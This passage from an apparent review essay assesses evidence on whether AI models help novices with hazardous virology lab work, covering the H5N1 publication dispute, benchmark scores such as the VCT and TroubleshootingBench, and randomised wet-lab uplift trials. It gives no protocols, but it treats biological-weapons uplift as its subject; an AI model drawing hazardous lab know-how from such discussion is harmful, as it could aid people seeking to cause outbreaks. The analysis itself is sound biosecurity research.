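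The workshop is illuminating, but it was a single event that Marris and colleagues organised and interpreted themselves. The biologists thought they had changed their emphasis because someone had misunderstood them, and they may have been right. A convenient claim can still be true, so if a biologist says that a technique has become easy while applying for a grant, the way to check is to watch people try it.

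Sceptics have incentives too. Tacit knowledge is a central idea in the sociology of science, so the more it matters, the more governments need sociologists' advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants officials to emphasise how difficult biological weapons are to make, because she thinks this would discourage people from trying. She quotes al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri, who wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to produce. Her advice may be good, but it gives analysts a reason to stress the difficulty whether or not the weapons are hard to make.

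In 2014 Claire Marris and Drew Endy, a leading American synthetic biologist, argued on Twitter about how many student teams in the iGEM competition could reconstruct a dangerous virus if the rules allowed it. Marris thought that none could, and Endy called this "wishful thinking". They agreed to disagree, and neither had the experimental evidence that could have settled the question.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

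In 2012 scientists used tacit knowledge as an argument for publishing research that some people considered dangerous. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, and had submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science*. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details of the methods, the first time it had made such a recommendation. Influenza researchers agreed to pause the work for three months while the debate continued, but the pause lasted about a year. The board later reversed its decision by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared in full.

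According to Engel-Glatter, supporters of publication said the methods were already in virology textbooks, so removing them from the papers would not stop anyone. They also said few people could repeat the work. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, thought it would take perhaps ten years of training and a well-equipped laboratory. In the roundtable, Egert adds that one of the studies took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and that the scientists condensed all this work into eight pages. Two members of the board, Michael Osterholm and David Relman, replied to the supporters that the complete methods would make it easier for many scientists to repeat the work.

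The two arguments for publication, that the technique is already well known and that it takes years to learn, are consistent. The first applies to experts, who might not need the paper, and the second to novices, who might not be able to use it. Neither covers people with some relevant training, who might save a lot of time if they had the details.

Engel-Glatter concludes that withholding the details would "significantly delay, but not prevent" a skilled and well-funded team. She still opposes withholding them, because it would also hold back legitimate research and because many people had already seen the information. These are reasonable grounds for publishing, but they don't show that the text was useless to someone with bad intentions, since a methods section that helps legitimate virologists would also help a malicious one with the same training.

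How much this matters depends on the size of the middle group, which AI could change. If AI can give a partly trained person some of the understanding that used to take years in a laboratory, more people will be able to use a published method, and the ten-year estimate will be less reassuring. The participants in 2012 relied on judgement on these questions, because nobody had given comparable groups the full and shortened versions of a paper to measure how much the details helped. Researchers could run that experiment safely with a harmless organism.

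## Tests of laboratory knowledge on a computer

An AI model that has learned the practical know-how missing from scientific papers should be able to answer questions about it. Developers test most of their leading models on such questions and publish the scores in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks.

A written test can cover only know-how that someone has put into words, because the question writer must also write the answer. In Collins's terms, some tests that are said to measure tacit knowledge mostly measure relational knowledge, along with some judgement, and leave out manual skill. This knowledge is still worth measuring, because the gaps that held up the laser builders and the cancer replications were often of this kind.

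### How experts write the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories, especially experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio developed the test and excluded general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Some questions include images, to test what virologists learn to recognise by eye.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer selects every true statement and no false ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses as its benchmark.

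That looks like a poor result for specialists, but the scoring is strict. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23.

Someone who judged 91% of the statements correctly would get about 57% of the questions right. So a model can score more than twice as high as the experts while being only moderately better at judging individual statements.

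LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is broader. Its multiple-choice questions cover scientific literature, figures, databases and DNA sequences, and one part, ProtocolQA, is about repairing laboratory protocols. For its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI made 108 ProtocolQA questions harder by removing the answer choices. Each question puts a serious error into a common published protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%.

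These protocols are public, so a model may have memorised them or be able to find the answers online. OpenAI originally reported that its o3 model scored 43%, just above the median scientist. After the company did more to remove such contamination, o3's score fell below the median.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test, TroubleshootingBench, that tries to avoid this problem. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had personally used, and they had to significantly change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake and gets a bad result. A model cannot look these procedures up, but it can reason from similar published ones, as an experienced scientist would. If it does well, the unpublished know-how was probably similar to what people had already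 written elsewhere.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Whether AI outperformed experts in 2025 depended on the test. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, even on questions in their own specialities. But in July, every model OpenAI tested on its version of ProtocolQA scored below the median scientist. This may be because test-takers have to recognise true statements on the VCT, but have to come up with the solution themselves on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA.

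The models did somewhat better on a third test, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It was meant to contain only questions that someone could answer by having tried a procedure, knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. All the models scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score.

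By 2026 the leading models were well ahead of the experts on the VCT.

| | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

Anthropic tested the Claude models, and SecureBio tested the GPT models. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT. SecureBio had previously seen this only from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol outscored every expert on three other biology tests as well. But many of the experts answered only some of the questions, so individual experts' scores are less reliable than the models'.

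Differences of a few points between models mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions that the company had recently updated its software for running the VCT. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% under the old version and 55% under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The highest scores in the table barely changed between April and September. The questions that models still get wrong may be harder, or some of the official answers may be wrong.

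Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, above the 36.4% of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI also gives a refusal-adjusted score of 63.5%. If the adjustment leaves out the questions the model declined to answer, the model declined about a quarter of the questions. The unadjusted score is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get, and the adjusted score is a better guide to what the model knows. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because scores may be approaching their ceiling.

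### Novices with AI

Zhang and colleagues measured how much 57 novices could get out of a model, which the model's own score does not show. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most of this group did a single task, either with AI or without it.

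Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and about 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two conditions. The percentage of questions answered correctly was about 3.4 times as high with AI (the risk ratio).

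On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while the experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

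Unequal time limits weaken the comparison with experts, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the experts had 15 to 30. The results show that a novice with AI and plenty of time can outscore an expert with neither. Only ten novices took the written tests, and a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse. Some of the study's participants also had experience evaluating language models, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. Still, the gap between the conditions is large enough that AI very probably helped.

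The best AI model alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On the molecular biology test it scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench it scored 60.5% to their 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that test posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

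Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices sometimes relied on AI too little. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify its output, and people who deferred to it more tended to score higher. When novices said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. AI gave novices many more correct answers but made them only somewhat better at telling which answers were correct. This supports part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that unskilled users cannot check instructions.

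### Plans by trained biologists

In planning trials, people write a complete plan, which is closer to what a project requires than separate answers are. A 2024 RAND study found little difference between attack plans made with a chatbot and those made with the internet alone. OpenAI's study that year, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, found that GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

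Newer models have helped more. In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who used Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64, and those with only the internet scored 0.37.

The graders also checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and even the best had two. The plans were much better with AI, but none would have worked. A group that goes from ten fatal mistakes to four is much closer to a working plan, but a measure of end-to-end success would have missed this, because every group would have scored zero.

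Only 12 people used Mythos Preview and six had the internet alone, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic's earlier trials show how much small groups can vary. Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, while those who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model wasn't necessarily worse, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in the 16 hours and the later groups had three.

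Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, averaging 4.0 fatal mistakes. The biologists who worked with it therefore appeared to do no better than the model alone, though the samples were small. Anthropic stresses that there would still be a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because even experts find the procedure difficult.

In a later defensive exercise, described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. However, the experts noticed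 that parts of the approach conflicted, which the model had not pointed out.

This exercise had no teams without AI, so it cannot measure uplift, and five plans is a very small sample. Its results fit the earlier suggestion that a language model can fill some of the gaps between specialities in a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that the teams never had to carry out their plans together, which she thinks takes longest to learn.

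### How much retrieval adds

These results do not separate what a model learned in training from what it finds by searching. That would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without search, and developers rarely publish that comparison for biology. OpenAI reports "some uplift from browsing" on the test it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. This is a little surprising, because the questions were meant to cover things people learn from experience or from colleagues. Either some of the answers were online, or related documents helped the models work them out.

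Outside testers, whose results appear in the same system card, came closer to measuring the effect. They chose ten advanced biology questions that required a thorough literature search, including some whose answers appeared in only one publication. ChatGPT agent, which can search and read over many steps, answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

That is a gain of two or three questions in ten, but it probably overstates the value of retrieval. The testers chose the questions because o3 usually got them wrong, so almost any different model had a good chance of scoring higher. ChatGPT agent may also have differed from o3 in ways unrelated to search. With only ten questions, one lucky answer changes the result by ten percentage points.

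The agent showed no such gain on troubleshooting. The same testers gave it 15 VCT questions that o3 usually failed, and it failed them too. OpenAI found that the agent, with browsing enabled, scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Search probably helps most when a particular document contains the answer, and less when the answer has to be pieced together from many sources or nobody has written it down.

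ChatGPT agent apparently changed while the testers were giving it 20 questions from two other biology tests. It stopped carrying out long series of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its performance dropped below o3's. The long series of steps may have been responsible for much of its earlier advantage, but nobody had planned the change or knew exactly what else was different.

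In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key scientific paper at the start. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI 53.4%, a difference that chance could explain. This task was the only one of the eight tests on which AI did not help. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, thinks supplying the paper probably reduced what AI could add.

If that is right, much of AI's usual advantage for novices comes from finding the right document, and disappears once they have it. But all the human participants had the paper, so the study did not measure how much it helped. The AI models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for the human participants.

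When asked how AI had been most useful, 35% of participants said by explaining concepts, 25% by finding information and only 12% by detecting errors. But when the researchers used language models to analyse the written answers, they found that people with AI corrected major errors more often and listed more sources, though the size of the difference in error correction was very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 6 to 67 percentage points). Zhang and colleagues infer that correcting errors, and to a lesser extent consulting sources, may account for the higher scores better than explaining concepts or finding information does. People may not be good judges of what helped them, but the analysis is not strong evidence either, because one AI system classified text that another had partly written.

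### From a right answer to a working experiment

The scores are good evidence against the idea that language models don't learn practical laboratory know-how. GPT-6 Astra could not have looked up the procedures in TroubleshootingBench, yet it diagnosed mistakes in them more often than most of the experts. It must have learned much relational knowledge from text, or be able to infer it. This fits Götting's suggestion that some of what looks like intuition is a large number of scattered facts.

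It is much less clear that someone with a failed experiment could get the same help. An expert who already knows the answer writes the test question, so it includes the details that matter. In a laboratory, the user has to notice those details and report them. A test question about the failed attempts to build Collins's laser would have had to mention where the capacitor was, but the people who made those attempts would probably not have told an AI system, because they had no idea that it mattered.

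Tests also penalize all wrong answers equally, although some do far more damage than others. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's, but they also found incorrect details that could set back people with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The harm from such errors depends on whether the user spots them, which is why the novices' overconfidence matters.

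Several of the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. On this evidence, AI does not remove the need for expertise, though it may reduce how much a person needs.

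Finally, the user has to do the laboratory work, and none of these tests required anyone to handle a sample. In the bench trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it, even though the trial used models from mid-2025 that were already outscoring most virologists on the VCT.

Written tests are therefore better for ruling danger out than for establishing it. A model that cannot answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help with troubleshooting, so low scores were once reassuring. On some of these tests, the leading models now outscore every expert who has taken them, so the scores are no longer reassuring, and a further rise of a few points would be very weak evidence of what a novice could do in the laboratory.

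## Randomised trials with novices in the laboratory

The most direct way to test whether AI helps novices in the laboratory is to have them attempt the work, with AI given to some of them at random. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. AI models had recently begun to outscore virologists on written tests, but according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that worked on the trial, it was still unclear whether novices could use AI to do bench work that they could not do without it.

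### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience. On a survey of laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30, the median was 3 in one group and 4 in the other. Most participants took a reasoning test at the end and averaged about 115, above the norm of 100.

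All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. These were mostly the models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

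The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teacher and no protocols. The organisers told them what to produce and left them to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but were not allowed to study at home.

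After a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants had four tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the first three, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Participants did not combine the tasks into one continuous project, so those who completed the core sequence did not fully show that they could carry out the whole process from start to finish.

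Hong and colleagues took unusual care to prevent bias. They registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Participants submitted samples under code numbers, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the scorers could not favour either group. The blinding mattered because Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, having realised that they had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the original mark. They still did not know who was in which group when they made the change.

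The participants knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind. Some in the internet group may have felt disadvantaged and tried less hard, or tried harder to prove themselves.

### Completion rates

The table shows the results for the core sequence and for cell culture. "Regular attenders" are the 128 people who met the trial's attendance requirement.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
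|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with AI. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two groups' completion rates would have been almost equal.

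The P value of 0.759 is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, not the chance that AI is useless. The trial therefore found no sign of a benefit on its main outcome.

The cell culture result is more favourable to AI but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.059). It passes the threshold among regular attenders, but attendance happens after random assignment, so the attenders in the two groups may differ in ways the original groups did not. This is less of a worry because each group had 64 regular attenders. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one P value of 0.059 or lower.

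The AI group was also faster. Half of its members had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. The median number of attempts needed was three with AI and four without, and in the warm-up exercise it was five with AI and eight without. This is what we would expect if AI helps people learn a manual skill faster but does not replace practice, though the results come from the easier parts of the trial.

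On the tasks other than cell culture and the warm-up, fewer than one person in five succeeded in either group. The AI group did slightly better on two of these tasks and slightly worse on one, and chance could easily explain all three differences.

### Partial progress

A completion rate counts both someone who gets most of the way through a task and someone who never starts it as failures. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of one task.

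The 22 steps are weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a group that is ahead early will tend to stay ahead. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

AI seems to have been especially useful for getting started, since more people in the AI group began each task. Outside the trial, this help would matter more to someone with a passing interest, who might give up at an early obstacle without it, than to a determined person, who would probably get past the obstacle anyway.

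It is also unclear whether a longer trial would have turned the AI group's lead into completed tasks. It might have if the group only needed more time. But if the last steps depend on skills that AI does little to teach, participants would have kept getting stuck on them.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single model, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks were likely to be similar. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the true figure is above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

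The core sequence estimate is above 1, even though the AI group completed the sequence slightly less often, because it also reflects the group's better results on other tasks. Including those results is reasonable when only nine people succeeded. But if AI helps with some kinds of work and not others, results from the tasks where it helps are a poor guide to the rest. Hong and colleagues also devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. A fair reading is that AI provided a modest benefit or none.

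### How large an effect the trial could have detected

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it had too few participants. The usual way to tell these apart is to ask how large a true effect would have to be for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For two equal groups and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

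n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% test and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Putting in the internet group's 6.6% and trying different values of p₂ shows that a rate of 20% gives

n = 6.19 × 0.222 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 76,

which is the size of the groups in the trial. So AI would have had to triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for the trial to detect the change reliably. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would more likely than not have missed it. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would have taken about 250 people in each group.

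Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives fairly similar results. They estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The interval around the actual result leads to much the same conclusion, since the data are reasonably compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but poor evidence against a moderate effect, which could still matter if many people were trying.

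Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that difference. But the tasks were harder than they expected, and so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between them.

### What forecasters had expected

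Nearly everyone else was wrong in the same direction, including the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed. The forecasters were too optimistic about novices in general, but they were more wrong about AI. Their median forecasts implied that AI would add 15 percentage points, and it added none.

The forecasters may have put too much weight on written tests, where the models were already doing very well. But people who predict the results of social science experiments usually overestimate effects too, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the error may have little to do with biology or AI.

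Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 65 of the original 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial had surprised the respondents but could not rule out a doubling, and its models were already going out of date.

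The 15 respondents who had forecast the trial most accurately started with a somewhat lower estimate of the risk, 0.18%, and lowered it to 0.10%. The group was small and its estimates varied widely, so this is at most a hint that people who understood the difficulty of bench work were less worried about outbreaks.

### What novices achieved without AI

The internet group had documents and videos but no teacher or chatbot, and more than half of its members succeeded at cell culture. Biologists usually learn this work from a mentor, and it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

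This result counts partly against Olvera, who argued that novices working alone would watch their cultures fail and might not understand why for weeks, if ever. She was right that it would be slow, since the typical participant needed most of the eight weeks, but "if ever" was too pessimistic for most of them. The result fits better with Jia and colleagues' view that people can become competent at routine laboratory work within weeks.

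Hong and colleagues describe the internet group's success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated. People may generally have expected a lower rate, but the researchers had assumed 53% in their own planning calculation, which was almost exactly the observed rate. They overestimated success on the other two core tasks, where they had assumed that at least 42% of the internet group would succeed.

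The low completion rate for the whole core sequence supports the sceptics. Fewer than 10% of the participants completed all three tasks, which a trained biologist would consider ordinary, even though they were given all the equipment and had no need to hide. However, some of the failures may not reflect a lack of manual skill, because a later analysis of the participants' transcripts and notebooks found that AI often gave them wrong advice.

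The same few participants seem to have succeeded at several tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who passed both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have passed both. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Ability probably explains some of this overlap. The odds of success at cell culture nearly doubled with every 15 additional points on the reasoning test (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94 times).

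The average result across 153 people may therefore be a poor guide to what an exceptionally able novice could do. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were exceptional too, and in both cases the most capable people matter most for risk. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture, and the groups were too small for them to detect any but large differences.

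### YouTube and the chatbots

In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This makes sense, since a video can show how fast someone moves and what healthy cells look like, while a written answer can only describe them.

However, the survey compared YouTube with individual AI models, so it does not show that YouTube was more useful than AI as a whole. The AI group could choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and if satisfied users divided their votes among the three, each would look less popular than AI was overall.

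Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and at least 60% uploaded images for the models to examine. Those who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence that AI did not help, because people whose cells keep dying have more to ask about, so their difficulties may have caused the heavier use.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were not just having a worse time. The AI users may have started with unrealistic hopes or noticed the models' mistakes.

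### From the trial to the outside world

Several features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. The organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real project would have to acquire. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and gave them short, separate goals. They also checked the samples participants submitted and returned some test results within a day, so participants quickly learned whether they had succeeded.

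Other features made the trial harder than working at home. A committed person could work more than four hours a day, read in the evenings, and continue for a year instead of eight weeks. The organisers released some tasks partway through, one only in the 23rd session, which left little time to learn it. They also forbade participants to ask anyone for help, whereas a novice at home could post a question on a forum.

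These differences affect how many people succeed, but their effect on the gap between people with and without AI is less clear. More time might let the internet group catch up, or it might let the AI group finish what it had started. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and AI might help with those tasks a great deal or hardly at all.

### The Los Alamos study

Hong and colleagues describe the few other published studies of hands-on laboratory work as small, short or both. In one, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used only the internet, and five also used ChatGPT o1. The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

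| People who succeeded, out of five | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

Chance could easily explain the AI group's seemingly substantial lead in the first row. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish on the first attempt, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about one time in four. For the second row, the equivalent probability is one in two. Even if all five people in the AI group had finished within two attempts, the difference from the internet group's three would not have been statistically significant.

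Staff also helped participants who were stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted everyone to get as far as possible, but because of this help, the results do not show what people could do with text alone. They acknowledge that, for this reason, the internet group's success should not count as "ground truth".

The study is more useful for what the researchers observed. In preparatory work, they used a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, expecting untrained people to prefer this to reading. But people found it distracting and generally went back to written instructions. Some disliked its voice or thought it interrupted too often. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, though people then complained that reading its long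 answers slowed their work.

This need not conflict with the Active Site participants' enthusiasm for YouTube, because a recorded video shows an expert doing the task correctly and viewers can pause it. The camera version of ChatGPT had the much harder job of understanding an unfamiliar room while someone was trying to work in it. An AI system that could do this well would be closer to a colleague at the next bench, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

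Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to achieve statistical significance in studies like this. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that it is better to record in detail what participants do and where they go wrong. Their observations show the value of this detail, and the Active Site trial would have been less informative if it had recorded only whether people finished. But differences between people are the reason to use large groups and random assignment. With five people in each group, nobody can tell whether AI made the difference or the AI group happened to include two people with steadier hands.

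They also suggest making tasks harder for the internet group, for instance by setting a time limit or mislabelling samples, so that any benefit from AI can be detected. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its core sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI. A good task for measuring uplift is neither too easy nor too hard, and researchers may need to try a task on a fair number of people to find out how difficult it is.

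### Newer models and more experienced people

The Active Site trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, led by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat could find more uplift. No results from a bench trial that used 2026 models seem to have been published yet.

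The nearest thing to a conflicting result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in the institute's internal studies, novices could complete difficult bench work with help from a language model. This is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which some novices with AI also succeeded. To tell whether AI made the difference, we would need to know how many novices succeeded without it.

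UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that novices who used AI to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute had checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to make sure its scoring was realistic. This is strong evidence that AI improves novices' plans, but it doesn't show that the novices could have carried them out. The institute says it also studies how people use models during wet-lab work and hopes to publish more of those results.

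Some developers are starting wet-lab trials of their own. The American AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its trials for more capable models are at an early stage. For Beam itself, it ran only a small planning exercise, with no laboratory work. The exercise compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk. That comparison is relevant to a release decision, but it would not show how much help either model gives beyond what is already on the internet. Reflection notes that the exercise was too small to be statistically significant and did not test tacit knowledge.

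*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review of the field, still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and added that the size of any uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. People with some training might gain more than novices, as the sceptics would expect, or less, because they already know much of what AI could tell them.

The Active Site and Los Alamos studies cannot settle this because both recruited only novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now but warns that such trials will be much harder to run. Experts can attempt more difficult work, which takes longer and is harder to make safe, and far fewer of them are available to recruit.

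## Why the novices failed: evidence from transcripts and notebooks

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence in the Active Site trial. Some readers took this to confirm that bench work depends on tacit skills a chatbot cannot supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. The completion rates can't show which explanation is right, because clumsy work and wrong instructions both end in a failed sample. But the participants kept laboratory notebooks, and the organisers saved their conversations with the models.

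These records take a lot of work to use. METR says one difficulty of running such trials is having to read hundreds of pages to find the wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published the results of such a search for one of the tasks, DNA assembly.

### One decision, checked against the notebooks

Rodriguez and colleagues examined a decision that participants could make entirely at a computer. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right materials from a stock the organisers supplied, and a method to go with them. Nobody could succeed without getting this right. The researchers also expected the models to give correct advice if the user provided enough information, and the notebooks would show what each person had done.

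Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues originally coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench, which looked like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

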